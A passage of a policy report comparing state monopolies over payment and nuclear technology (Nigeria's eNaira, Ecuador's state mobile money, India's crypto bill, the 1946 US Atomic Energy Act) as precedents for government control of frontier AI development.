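In December 2023, under a new governor, Olayemi Cardoso, the central bank allowed banks to open accounts for licensed cryptocurrency firms, though banks still could not hold or trade cryptocurrency themselves. But in February 2024 the government detained two executives of Binance, the world's largest exchange, and officials blamed the company for helping to push down the naira. Binance stopped dealing in naira the following month. In March 2025 a new securities law recognized digital assets and put them under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which settled the commission's old conflict with the central bank in the commission's favour.

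By then many Nigerians were using stablecoins. The International Monetary Fund's *Stablecoins in Nigeria* (2026) estimates that the country received about $59 billion in cryptocurrency of all kinds between July 2023 and June 2024. The bank ban was in force for nearly half of that period. Since 2019 Nigeria has taken in roughly 60% of the stablecoins that flow into sub-Saharan Africa. The $59 billion can't be compared directly with the $400 million of early 2022, because it covers far more tokens and far more ways of receiving them. Still, this is a very large market for something that banks were barred from handling for almost three years.

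The IMF attributes the growth mostly to economic conditions. The naira fell sharply in 2023 and 2024, inflation was high and dollars were hard to get through official channels. People therefore used dollar stablecoins to protect their savings and pay foreign suppliers. Sending $200 to the region by conventional means also costs about 9% on average. The IMF thinks attempts to suppress stablecoins are "likely to be only partly effective" and recommends a stable naira, clear rules for issuers, better data and faster official payments. It also warns that wide use of dollar tokens could weaken the central bank's control over the economy, which is similar to what the bank feared in 2021.

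### How the eNaira works

The eNaira opened to the public on 25 October 2021 as Africa's first central bank digital currency. *Nigeria's eNaira, One Year After* (Ree, 2023), a study for the IMF, lists three aims: to reach people without bank accounts, to make it cheaper for Nigerians abroad to send money home, and to make more of the informal economy visible to the tax authorities. About 38 million adults, 36% of the total, had no bank account, and people without one could not open an eNaira wallet until August 2022.

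Like the digital yuan in its early years, the eNaira is a claim on the central bank, pays no interest, and reaches the public through commercial banks. Its software, from the company Bitt, keeps records on a blockchain, a ledger that several computers maintain jointly. All of those computers belong to the central bank, so in practice, Ree notes, the system is very similar to a centrally managed database.

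The wallets come in grades, as China's do, with higher limits for customers who identify themselves more fully:

| What the customer provides | Daily limit in naira | Maximum balance in naira |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Phone number and verified national identity number | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Bank verification number | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Bank verification number, full identity documents and proof of address | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

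At the official exchange rate in mid-2022, the lowest daily limit was worth about $48. Merchants have no limits, but at the end of each day the system converts their eNaira into an ordinary bank deposit. This protects banks from losing deposits to the central bank, but it also prevents shops from building up an eNaira balance they could spend on supplies.

### The first year, and a figure that many people misread

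Ree used the central bank's weekly data. People downloaded half a million wallets in the first 25 days. The next 100,000 took 63 days, and the 100,000 after that took 143. By the end of November 2022 there were about 860,000 personal wallets, equal to 0.8% of Nigeria's active bank accounts. (The study gives the year as 2021, but its charts and the pace of downloads show that 2022 is correct.) About 100,000 merchants had wallets by the end of June, roughly one for every eleven that had a card terminal.

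Wallet holders made about 14,000 transactions a week on average, worth a total of 923 million naira. The average transaction was around 60,000 naira, or $145, which is more than holders of the two lowest grades of wallet could spend in a day. Most of the money must therefore have come from people with bank accounts, businesses or the banks themselves, and little from the people without accounts whom the eNaira was supposed to reach.

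The study's best-known number, 98.5%, is Ree's estimate of the share of wallets idle in any given week. The 14,000 weekly transactions equalled about 1.5% of the number of wallets, so at least roughly 98.5% made no payment that week. The *Nigeria CBDC Tracker*, published by the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group critical of central bank digital currencies, instead gives 98.5% as the share of wallets that nobody had ever used. Adedeji Olowe, founder of the lending-technology company Lendsqr, repeats this in TechCabal's *The CBN has a big plan for payments by 2028* (2026). The two shares can be very different, since even a bank card that its owner uses in two weeks of the year is idle in 96% of weeks.

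The study also reports about 802,000 transactions since launch, which is a better measure of how little people used their wallets. That is fewer than one transaction per wallet, so most holders cannot have made a second payment, though it is unknown how many never made any.

The popular version of the claim may have become roughly true later. In July 2024, according to the Human Rights Foundation, Cardoso said that 12% of the population had opened wallets and had made around 2.2 million transactions. Twelve percent of Nigerians is about 27 million people. Even if every transaction had involved two previously unused wallets, more than four-fifths of the wallets would never have been used.

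### The cash shortage of 2023

In December 2022 the central bank began replacing Nigeria's high-value banknotes. The old notes were due to stop being legal tender on 31 January 2023, but the bank could not print enough new ones in time. People queued outside banks for cash, and there were protests and riots. The Supreme Court ruled on the matter on 3 March, and ten days later the central bank extended the deadline to the end of the year.

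The Human Rights Foundation accuses the government of creating the cash shortage to push people onto the eNaira. As evidence, it quotes a deputy governor who said the currency needed "a little push from the government", and then-governor Godwin Emefiele, who wanted a completely cashless economy. Ree says the official aims were to fight crime and draw cash back into banks, and blames the shortage on the tight schedule and limited printing capacity. Officials clearly wanted people to use less cash, but there is little evidence that they planned the shortage.

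Tens of millions of people suddenly needed another way to pay, and although the eNaira was available to anyone with a phone, most of them chose something else. Transfers on the existing instant-payment system, which connects ordinary bank and payment apps, rose by about 46% in one month, according to TechCabal. The amount of eNaira in circulation grew from 2.55 billion naira at the end of 2022 to 12.53 billion in figures the central bank published in March 2024, but that was still only 0.37% of all Nigerian currency in circulation. Emefiele claimed that adoption had risen from 0.5% to 6%, but it is unclear what those percentages measured.

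When a government takes away a popular product in the hope that people will switch to a new official one, they may instead choose a substitute that already works. During Nigeria's banknote shortage, that substitute was private. People also went back to banknotes when they became available again.

### The central bank's verdict

On 1 June 2026 the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) launched a new strategy, *Payments System Vision 2028* (2026). In it, the bank says of the eNaira that "adoption has been slow", as quoted in TechCabal's *The eNaira struggled as a wallet*. The bank gives three reasons: other parties were too little involved in the design, resources were limited, and the bank had taken on advertising, signing up customers and finding uses for the product, "which are not core CBN functions". In November 2025 one of its officials, Musa Itopa Jimoha, had said more bluntly that Nigerians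 were not interested, that the central bank was not prepared to be a retail bank, and that the market already provided what people needed.

According to the strategy, the eNaira has processed about 22 billion naira ($16 million) since its launch. WeeTracker's *Nigeria Plans Salvage Job For Its eNaira Digital Currency Flop* (2026) compares this with nearly one quadrillion naira of electronic payments in 2024 alone. At that rate, Nigeria processes 22 billion naira of electronic payments in about twelve minutes. The eNaira total is also hard to reconcile with the IMF study, since 923 million naira a week would have added up to more than 50 billion by November 2022. Perhaps the earlier data included transfers between banks that the new total excludes.

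The central bank plans to keep the eNaira but turn it from a wallet that competes with banks into infrastructure for particular kinds of payment. Within Nigeria, it would be used for public salaries, pensions and welfare. ITEdgeNews' *CBN Moves eNaira From Pilot to Core Payment Rail* describes plans to connect it to government payroll systems, make it work offline and let the payer restrict what a recipient can buy. For payments abroad, the bank proposes linking it to other central banks' digital currencies. TechCabal's *Beyond financial inclusion, Nigeria’s central bank is chasing regional payments leadership* reports that the bank also aims to make African trade less dependent on foreign currencies.

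The central bank has a very ambitious target for domestic payments: it wants all government payments to individuals to go through its digital currency by 2028. Olowe objects in TechCabal that this ties the income of the poorest Nigerians to a product they have so far declined to use, and that the bank should make people want the eNaira first. Olowe also reports that the wallet app had disappeared from Google's app store and that the dialling code for people without internet access had stopped working. The expansion plan relies on that code. Olowe has an interest here, as the founder of a project that competes for the central bank's attention, but the complaints about the app and the dialling code are about whether the eNaira works.

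If the government does pay every pension in eNaira, the number of transactions will rise sharply even if pensioners don't want to use it. How long they keep the money in their wallets would be better evidence of whether they want to use eNaira than how often they are paid.

The central bank is now much more interested in the private tokens it once tried to keep away from banks. Its strategy mentions stablecoins at least 68 times, according to TechCabal's *How stablecoins became part of Nigeria’s central bank’s plan for payments*.

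### Why so few people used it

Distrust of the naira explains much of the demand for stablecoins but little of the eNaira's low uptake. By mid-2022 the naira had lost 60% of its value against the dollar since October 2014, and inflation was above 16%. Anyone trying to escape the naira had no reason to want a digital version of it. But bank apps also hold naira, and Nigerians use them constantly, so a weak currency cannot explain why people preferred those apps to the eNaira.

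Exchange-rate policy blocked one of the eNaira's intended uses, receiving remittances. At the end of 2022, a dollar bought about 60% more naira on the street than at the official rate. A family that received money from abroad and converted it into eNaira at the official rate would have lost more than a third of its street value, far more than the roughly 8% that companies such as Western Union charged. Ree argues that lower transfer fees could not make up for that loss. Stablecoins avoid the problem because the recipient can sell them at whatever rate a buyer will pay.

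People may also have distrusted the state as a supplier. For *A Cross-Country Evaluation of Sentiment Toward Digital Payment Systems in Africa* (2026), Agadagba, Kilasara and colleagues interviewed 90 people in Nigeria, Tanzania and Zimbabwe in 2025 about how they choose between payment methods. Many trusted governments to protect them from scams but not to build reliable products or look after customers. This fits the Nigerian experience, although the interviews covered five kinds of payment system and were not mainly about the eNaira.

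The best-supported explanation for the eNaira's low use is that it did little that a bank app could not already do. Early users said this, and the central bank eventually said it too. The strongest evidence comes from the cash shortage, when Nigerians paid by phone but overwhelmingly did so without the eNaira. This rules out the explanation that they simply preferred banknotes to any digital payment.

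It is much harder to tell a poor product from poor distribution. Banks were supposed to promote the eNaira but earned fees from the transfers it would replace. One bank executive told David-West and Umukoro, researchers who studied the currency, "there must be something for us inside." Infusion Lawyers add that the mobile money companies, which already served people without bank accounts, had no part in the project. Few shops accepted the eNaira because few customers had it, which in turn gave customers little reason to get it. In Ree's model, such a network shrinks to a small core if it has fewer than a certain number of users, and grows by itself if it has more. If so, even a good product could have failed because it started with too few users. The central bank changed the access rules, the technology and the promotion in overlapping stages, so it is impossible to tell from its figures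 which obstacle mattered most.

The bank ban seems to have made little difference to the eNaira. Hardly anyone used the currency in its first two years, while the ban was in force, and its share of currency in circulation was still 0.37% in figures published in February 2025, after the ban had ended. As in China, the restricted product and the official one mostly served different purposes, so banning one was unlikely to move many users to the other. The ban's effect on cryptocurrency is harder to judge. It very probably pushed trade from exchanges to peer-to-peer platforms, as the IMF concludes, but the naira was falling over the same years, and nobody knows how much larger the market would have been if banks had been free to serve it.

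## Ecuador's state mobile money and India's shelved bill

Ecuador came closer than China or Nigeria to outlawing direct rivals to its own product. A 2014 law gave the central bank the exclusive right to issue electronic money, and the bank then launched Dinero Electrónico, a payment service for mobile phones. The service closed in 2018 with about $11 million in its accounts. Indian officials drafted a bill that would have banned cryptocurrency and provided for a digital rupee, but the government never put it to a vote. India later launched the digital rupee without banning cryptocurrency.

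### What the 2014 law reserved for the state

Ecuador has used the US dollar since 2000, when it gave up its own currency, the sucre, during a financial crisis. The Monetary and Financial Code, published in the official gazette on 12 September 2014 (Registro Oficial, 2014), kept the dollar. It also allowed only the central bank to issue electronic money and required the bank to back this money with its liquid assets.

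Another article of the code forbids people to issue money, or to circulate or accept money that the regulator has not authorized. Offenders face criminal penalties and lose both the money and anything they bought with it. The common claim that Ecuador banned bitcoin, which appears in Dowd's *So far, Central Bank Digital Currencies have failed* (2024), appears to rest on this article. But the article does not mention bitcoin, and *Ecuador Bans Bitcoin*, a 2015 King's Review essay by a researcher who had done fieldwork in Quito, called the legal status of cryptocurrency unclear. The central bank later said that people could buy and sell bitcoin online but that it was not an authorized means of payment, Ecuador Times reported. In 2024 the bank's head repeated that it had not banned investment in cryptoassets, according to Primicias' *El Banco Central no ha prohibido la inversión en criptoactivos,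 dice Gerente*. Trading continued, and Primicias' *El mercado de bitcoins mueve USD 400 millones al año en Ecuador* put it at about $400 million a year.

The monopoly on electronic money had more effect. Cards, cheques and bank transfers remained legal, but a phone company could not start its own version of M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that lets people without bank accounts pay each other by phone. Ecuador seems to have had no large private service of this kind in 2014, so the law mainly prevented future competitors. A ban on private AGI would work similarly if it took effect before any company had built AGI.

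The government relaxed the monopoly in 2016. Banks, cooperatives and other firms could then develop their own electronic money services, but only on the central bank's platform, according to Ecuador Times' *Central Bank will not be the only one that opens e-money accounts* (2016).

### Why a dollarized country wanted electronic money

Ecuador's central bank cannot print dollars. When people want banknotes, it has to sell other assets to get them, which drains the country's reserves. After oil prices fell in 2008, cash ran short. The fullest account of what followed is *Dinero Electrónico*, by Arauz, Garratt and Ramos (2021). In a summary published by Duke University, they cite an estimate from the time that people made 82% of retail payments in cash and only 10% by bank transfer. Officials wanted more people to pay by phone so that the country would need fewer banknotes. They also wanted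 to reach people without bank accounts.

The central bank first launched the service in 2012, but private banks objected to the central bank running it. The central bank replaced it with a service that could only move money from existing accounts at financial institutions. The government restored the original design in February 2014, seven months before the new code.

Dinero Electrónico worked on the most basic mobile phones because it used USSD, a system of text menus that needs no internet connection. To open an account, a customer dialled in, entered a national identity number and answered security questions. There was no form to fill in and no minimum deposit. The customer then took cash to an authorized outlet, which credited the account. Accounts became available on 23 December 2014, and people could start spending from them in February 2015.

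The state's mobile money was cheaper than what the banks offered, and payments arrived immediately. Sending a few dollars to another person cost 2 cents at most, while a transfer between banks could cost 45 cents and take one or two days. A shop paid between 2 and 20 cents to receive a payment, compared with 4.5% to 10% of the sale for a credit card.

### Many accounts, little money

The central bank expected 500,000 users in the first year. Gerard, in *Sistema de Dinero Electrónico (2014–2018)*, counts only 5,000 by the end of 2015, and Dowd says the accounts opened that year came to less than 1% of the target. Both figures look too low. King's Review reported about 46,000 accounts during 2015, and Koyuntura (2016), an economics bulletin from a university in Quito, gives 53,000 for April 2016 and 202,000 for later that year. The 2015 and April 2016 counts are still only about a tenth of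 the first-year target.

Gerard reports that there were 402,515 accounts by the end of 2017. Customers had never used 71% of them, according to Arauz and his co-authors. (The eNaira's 98.5% figure, by contrast, is not the share never used.) Customers had used only 10% of accounts to pay for goods or services.

Over its life, the system handled $62 million in 5.1 million transactions. The $11 million on deposit at the end was about 0.04% of the $24.5 billion in cash that Ecuadorians were using. But the average transaction was about $12, the size of an everyday purchase, while the averages for the eNaira and the digital yuan were in the hundreds of dollars. If 29% of the accounts were ever active, those accounts averaged about 44 transactions each over three years. So a modest number of ordinary people seem to have used the service much as its designers intended.

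In 2016, to attract more users, the government began refunding two percentage points of value added tax on purchases made with electronic money. Usage rose, but mostly because existing users made more transactions. Public employees could ask for part of their salary in electronic money, but only 490 of them, about 0.1%, received it that way in 2017. Public bodies had never set up a standard procedure for this. The government could not force people to use the service, because the code forbids the state to make private persons accept any money other than US dollars.

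### The end of the monopoly

Rafael Correa, the president who had introduced the system, left office in 2017. In August his successor, Lenín Moreno, announced an agreement with the private banks' association to hand the system over to the banks, as CuencaHighLife's *Digital money system to go private in 2018* (2017) reported. The National Assembly approved an economic reform law late that year, and the Quito Chamber of Commerce complained that it left electronic money with the central bank. Moreno then changed the law with a partial veto, and it took effect on 29 December.

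Banco Central del Ecuador's public notice *A la ciudadanía* (2018) set out the closure. The central bank stopped opening accounts the day the law took effect. Customers could add money until 28 February 2018 and spend or withdraw it until 31 March, and the bank would close all accounts by 16 April. Customers did not rush to withdraw their money. On 15 March, they still had $10.6 million in their accounts, according to Radio Macarena's *Cuentas dinero electrónico dejarán de funcionar* (2018).

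The law gave the banks until June 2018 to provide a replacement, but they did not launch their mobile wallet, BIMO, until late 2019. It required a smartphone, an internet connection and a bank account, although customers could open a basic account without documents. Users could pay no more than $50 at a time and $300 a month, and each payment cost 9 cents. By May 2020 BIMO had 89,000 accounts, 96% of them held by people who already had bank accounts. These figures are early, but they suggest that ending the monopoly did not quickly help the people Dinero Electrónico was supposed to reach.

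In 2023 the central bank could still operate electronic payments, as could private institutions, under the version of the code quoted in Junta de Política y Regulación Monetaria's *Resolución JPRM-2023-014-M* (2023).

### Hostile banks or a distrusted central bank

Andrés Arauz and his co-authors argue that opposition from private banks contributed significantly to the programme's end, and that such projects need the banks' support or at least acquiescence. Arauz is hardly neutral. He helped design the system in 2009, according to Fortune (2022), and The Crypto Syllabus' *Andrés Arauz on Crypto & the Global South* calls him one of its architects. He also held posts in the central bank and the government, and narrowly lost the 2021 presidential election.

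The evidence for his explanation is still good. The banks forced the withdrawal of the 2012 version and negotiated the 2017 handover, and the central bank's general manager under Moreno acknowledged that their opposition had mattered. Their opposition explains the programme's closure better than it explains why most customers never used their accounts. The paper's summary attributes the low use to the central bank's own mistakes. The central bank signed up outlets one at a time, so there were few places to deposit cash and some had queues. It could have gone through a few wholesalers to recruit the thousands of shops and street vendors selling phone credit.

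The economist Lawrence White blames a lack of public trust. White, of George Mason University and the libertarian Cato Institute, opposed the project from the start. CuencaHighLife's *Ecuador’s digital currency begins use in official transactions* quotes an early paper in which he could explain the project only as a "fiscal maneuver". When the project closed, White called the change from state monopoly to open competition "an important victory for the people of Ecuador", according to HRF's *Ecuador CBDC Tracker*. Dowd agrees that Ecuadorians trusted private banks more than a government that had defaulted on its debts.

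Many Ecuadorians had good reason to worry, because in the crisis that ended the sucre, the authorities had frozen bank accounts and inflation had destroyed savings. Critics feared that the government would create electronic dollars unbacked by real ones and use them to pay its bills. It does not seem to have done so. Arauz and his co-authors say the central bank always held more than enough banknotes to meet expected withdrawals, and Gerard, a critic of the project, also found no sign that the government had created unbacked dollars.

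A 2016 poll by the newspaper El Comercio supports the distrust explanation. Ecuador Times' *86.3% does not want an account for electronic money* (2016) reports that 86.3% of 2,912 readers did not want an account. Of those who answered a further question, 70.5% said they would not use electronic money because the central bank ran it. But these readers chose to take part, and people who read a national newspaper online are unlikely to be typical of Ecuadorians without bank accounts.

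The two explanations overlap, because the banks helped to spread the distrust. In June 2015 the head of their association said on television that he would not sign up for electronic money because he expected the authorities to misuse it. Distrust of the central bank also can't fully explain the low use. If it did, BIMO, a wallet from the trusted private banks, should have attracted many of the people who had stayed away, but at first it attracted very few. Its smartphone requirement makes this an imperfect test. Distrust probably kept many people from depositing money, while the shortage of outlets gave even willing users little reason to keep using the system. The banks' opposition then ended the programme once a president friendlier to them took office.

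### India's order to banks and the draft ban

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, began with the same measure that Nigeria adopted three years later. In April 2018 it ordered the banks and other institutions it supervised to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies, and gave them three months to end existing relationships. A trade association representing exchanges challenged the order in court.

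While the case was pending, a committee of senior officials recommended going much further by banning all cryptocurrencies except any issued by the state. The government released the report in July 2019. *Virtual Currencies in India*, a summary by the legislative research group PRS India, describes the committee's draft bill. Anyone who mined, held, sold, issued or used cryptocurrency could go to prison for up to ten years, and a repeat offender would face at least five. Advertising cryptocurrency or helping others use it could bring up to seven years in prison. Owners would have 90 days to dispose of their coins. Researchers and teachers could still work with the underlying technology.

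This was far stricter than China's rules, which do not make owning cryptocurrency a crime. The bill would have imposed its ban at once. It allowed the government to approve a digital rupee as legal tender later, after consulting the Reserve Bank's board, but did not require it to. The committee recommended only an "open mind" about an official currency, and warned that it would need expensive infrastructure and could suffer from power cuts and poor internet connections.

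### The Supreme Court's test of proportionality

On 4 March 2020 India's Supreme Court struck down the Reserve Bank's order in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v Reserve Bank of India*. The court accepted that the Reserve Bank had the power to act against virtual currencies even before they caused any harm. But India's constitution protects the right to carry on a trade, so the order also had to be proportionate to the risk, and the Reserve Bank should have considered milder measures.

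The order failed that test. It cut exchanges off from the banking system, which threatened their entire business. Yet the Reserve Bank could not show that any institution it supervised had been harmed by dealing with them, and it had not properly considered alternatives to cutting them off completely. The court also noted that the Reserve Bank maintained that virtual currencies were not banned, and that government committees had produced two draft bills that took opposite positions.

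The judgment concerned a regulator's order and left Parliament free to pass a ban. India's constitution expressly allows laws that create a state monopoly in a trade. Under a similar constitution, a government would have a stronger legal case for banning private AI development if it passed a statute and had evidence of harm than if it ordered cloud companies to drop their AI customers.

### A digital rupee without a ban

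The government returned to the idea in 2021 with a bill to prohibit "private" cryptocurrencies and create a framework for an official one. It twice listed the bill among its planned business but never formally introduced it or published the text. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduction of Cryptocurrency and Regulation of Official Digital Currency Bill, 2021* dates these listings to 29 January and 23 November, describes them as introductions to the lower house, and marks the bill as under deliberation both times.

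Instead, India taxed cryptocurrency. From April 2022 it taxed gains at 30% and did not let investors deduct losses on one coin from gains on another. From July it also required buyers or exchanges to withhold 1% of the value of most sales, which gave the tax authorities a record of who was trading.

The Reserve Bank began a public trial of the digital rupee in December 2022. By the end of March 2025, about 10.2 billion digital rupees (roughly $120 million) were in circulation, up from 2.3 billion a year earlier. This was about 0.03% of the value of India's banknotes. The trial had about 6 million users, who held an average of around $20 each. A ban on cryptocurrency would not have removed the digital rupee's competition from UPI, a payment system that connects ordinary bank accounts. Most Indians with a smartphone could already use UPI to send money instantly and for free.

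## The US government's atomic energy monopoly, 1946 to 1954

From 1946 to 1954 the US government owned every plant in the country that could make bomb material in quantity, and all the material those plants made. No private company could run a nuclear power station. Advocates of a government AI project cite this precedent more than any other, usually under the name of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The peacetime monopoly is the closer comparison, because the Manhattan Project had no private competitors to ban and Congress imposed the ban a year after the war ended.

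### What the 1946 Act reserved for the state

In late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control of atomic energy. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). Congress instead adopted a compromise by Senator Brien McMahon that created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The House passed it 265 to 79, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Commission took over the wartime plants and laboratories in January 1947.

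The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made all fissionable material in the country the Commission's property. It defined this material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the Commission decided could release a lot of energy through a chain reaction. A laboratory could keep some with permission but could not own it. Former owners received compensation, and anyone who thought the sum too low could take half of it and sue for more.

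The Act also made it a crime to own a plant that produced fissionable material. It exempted research facilities that were too small, in the Commission's opinion, to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. An AI law could similarly ban any training run that a regulator judged capable of producing a dangerous model, instead of setting a fixed FLOP threshold. The threshold would then change with the technology, but companies would be less certain about what was legal.

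The ban also applied to every federal agency except the Commission, because the Act's definition of a "person" included them. The Army, for example, could not make its own plutonium. The Commission itself needed the President's consent at least once a year to produce weapons.

A more technical restriction kept private companies from owning civilian reactors. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel turns some of it into plutonium, which is fissionable. The Act did not allow the Commission to license any activity that produced fissionable material as a side effect, apart from research and work in the Commission's own plants. In practice this ruled out private nuclear power stations, even though the Act's opening section lists "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims.

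The Act barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Inventors had to report such inventions to the Commission, generally within 60 days. The Commission could also require owners of patents on civilian inventions to license them to others for a reasonable royalty.

The Act also created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. This information was secret unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Read literally, the definition covered even the calculations of a physicist who had never worked for the government. A similar rule for AI would make unpublished training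 methods secret from the moment a researcher thought of them.

Breaking the ban on production carried up to five years in prison, or up to twenty if the offender meant to help a foreign country. If the offender meant to injure the United States, the maximum was death, but only if the jury recommended it. Passing on restricted data with that intent carried the same maximum.

Congress oversaw the Commission through a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. The committee had a right to full and current information about the Commission's work. This partly answers the worry that voters could not hold a classified AI project to account, though voters had to trust the committee's eighteen members to do so for them.

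### Private companies ran the plants

The government paid for and owned the plants, but most of the people in them worked for companies or universities that ran the sites under contract. The Manhattan Project had already used this arrangement. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Monsanto ran research at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for a time. Western Electric, the telephone equipment maker, later managed the Sandia laboratory, which turned bomb designs into weapons the armed forces could use.

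According to Davis's *GOCO History in DOE*, the government used contractors because, even in wartime, it probably could not have recruited the managers, scientists and engineers it needed if they had been forced to become government employees. Davis directed the Commission's reactor development from 1955 to 1958 and had reason to favor the system, but other evidence supports his account. Several universities had asked for Brookhaven National Laboratory, and it was operating a year after they first met to discuss it.

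The 1946 Act gave the Commission close control over its contractors. They had to report on their work, accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's security rules and get permission to subcontract. The FBI investigated everyone who needed access to restricted data. The Commission could also change contractors. When the University of California declined to keep running Sandia in 1948, Western Electric replaced it.

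Uranium mining stayed private. Prospectors could search for uranium and mine it, but once it was out of the ground they needed a licence to transfer more than trivial amounts. The Commission offered geological information, built roads and set a fixed price. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the Commission was the only legal buyer of uranium from 1947 to 1966.

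The monopoly therefore rested on government ownership and permission. A government could do the same for frontier AI by owning the data centres and model weights and paying the existing developers to do the training. However, an AI company that became a contractor would give up its main product, whereas atomic work was only one of General Electric's many businesses.

### Weapons production

The Commission's main job was making bombs, and it eventually made a great many. The figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993):

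| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Combined yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 |

In its first year the Commission added only four weapons to the stockpile. Staff had left after the war, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes a lull at Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge. Production increased as relations with the Soviet Union worsened in 1947 and 1948, and the Commission built several new plants in the early 1950s. Its legal monopoly stayed the same throughout, so the increase must have come mainly from political urgency and money.

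The Commission also tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The state programme succeeded by the measure the government cared about most. Its success shows that a government can run a difficult technical programme for years in peacetime, at least when contractors do much of the work. It isn't evidence that a state monopoly outperforms private companies, because there was never going to be a private market in atomic bombs.

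### Secrets and the Soviet bomb

The government's record on secrecy is much worse. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test.

The most damaging leaks came before the Act. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information about it to the Soviet Union. The US government also published a good deal itself, including the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the project had worked, which it released in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes an unlucky slip in the report's editing. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem that had poisoned the Hanford reactors, and the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two, and the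 deletion drew their attention to the problem.

The United States also tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an Anglo-American trust quickly gained control of uranium sources outside the United States, giving the two countries a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium. Soviet ore was often only 1% or 2% uranium, and export controls covered equipment that might help process it.

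These measures seem to have misled American analysts more than they delayed the Soviet project. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 most likely, and it repeated that date five days before the test. It had good evidence that the date was wrong. A chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much was extracting uranium metal, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. Analysts discounted the evidence because it did not fit their estimate of Soviet ore reserves. That estimate relied on pre-war geology, but the Soviets had since found usable deposits in the Urals.

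Steury lists other Soviet advantages that the analysts neglected, including espionage, published information and captured German scientists. Soviet physicists also knew for certain that a bomb would work, and no secrecy law could undo that. An AI laboratory that demonstrates a new capability likewise shows its rivals that the capability is possible, even if it publishes nothing about the method.

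It's hard to say how much secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science policy, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They also recommended sharing the basic science and keeping only manufacturing and military details secret. Counting from the first American test, the Soviet Union took slightly more than four years. It might have needed several more years without spies, or less time with free access to American research.

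Secrecy also lost the United States some goodwill. The 1946 Act barred the Commission from sharing industrial information with any country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also cut off information to Britain and Canada, although both had contributed to the wartime project. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. By the time Congress relaxed the domestic monopoly in 1954, three countries had atomic weapons.

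### Civilian power

The Commission was the first to generate usable electricity from a reactor, at its test station in Idaho in December 1951. By 1953 the same small reactor was producing more fuel than it consumed. But the Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, to the grid in June 1954, and Britain opened the much larger Calder Hall station in October 1956. The first full-scale American station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not begin supplying power until December 1957.

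The Soviet and British stations also came from state monopolies, so monopoly does not by itself explain why the American station came later, even if a company hoping to sell electricity would have had more reason to hurry. Calder Hall, the British station, also made plutonium for weapons. Shippingport, the American station, was a government project too. The Commission owned the reactor, Westinghouse built it, and a local utility ran the station.

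The low priority given to civilian power probably explains more of the delay. Davis recalls that the Commission set up its reactor division mainly to serve the Navy's programme under Captain Hyman Rickover, and that civilian power was at first one small branch among several. The submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, almost three years before Shippingport supplied any electricity. American utilities also had plenty of cheap coal, oil and gas, so few people were demanding reactors.

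A state AI programme carries a similar risk. A public laboratory that answers mainly to the defence department may produce excellent military systems but be slow to build any for hospitals and schools, and under a monopoly nobody else could legally supply them.

### Opening the field in 1954 and 1964

Congress wrote in the opening section of the 1946 Act that it expected to revise the law, and in another section it required the Commission to report to the President whenever a civilian use of atomic energy became practical. By the early 1950s several groups of manufacturers and utilities had begun studying reactor designs with the Commission's permission, and they wanted to own what they built.

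The case for strict secrecy had also weakened. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that the Soviet and British bombs had ended the American monopoly on atomic weapons. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed spreading peaceful uses of atomic energy around the world. American companies could hardly lead that effort while they were not allowed to own reactors.

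The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) replaced the 1946 Act that August and let companies build, own and run reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. Permission alone did not create an industry, because companies and their insurers feared the cost of a serious accident. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised public money for claims beyond what private insurance would cover. The first large station built entirely with private money, Dresden in Illinois, opened in 1960.

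In 1964, ten years after it allowed private reactors under license, Congress also allowed private ownership of the fuel. Utilities had started to order large reactors on commercial terms. If the government had continued to own the fuel, taxpayers would have had to finance a growing stock of it for private power companies. The government also had plenty of uranium by then, so it had less reason to keep it all. Congress phased in the change, and private ownership of power-reactor fuel became compulsory only in the 1970s.

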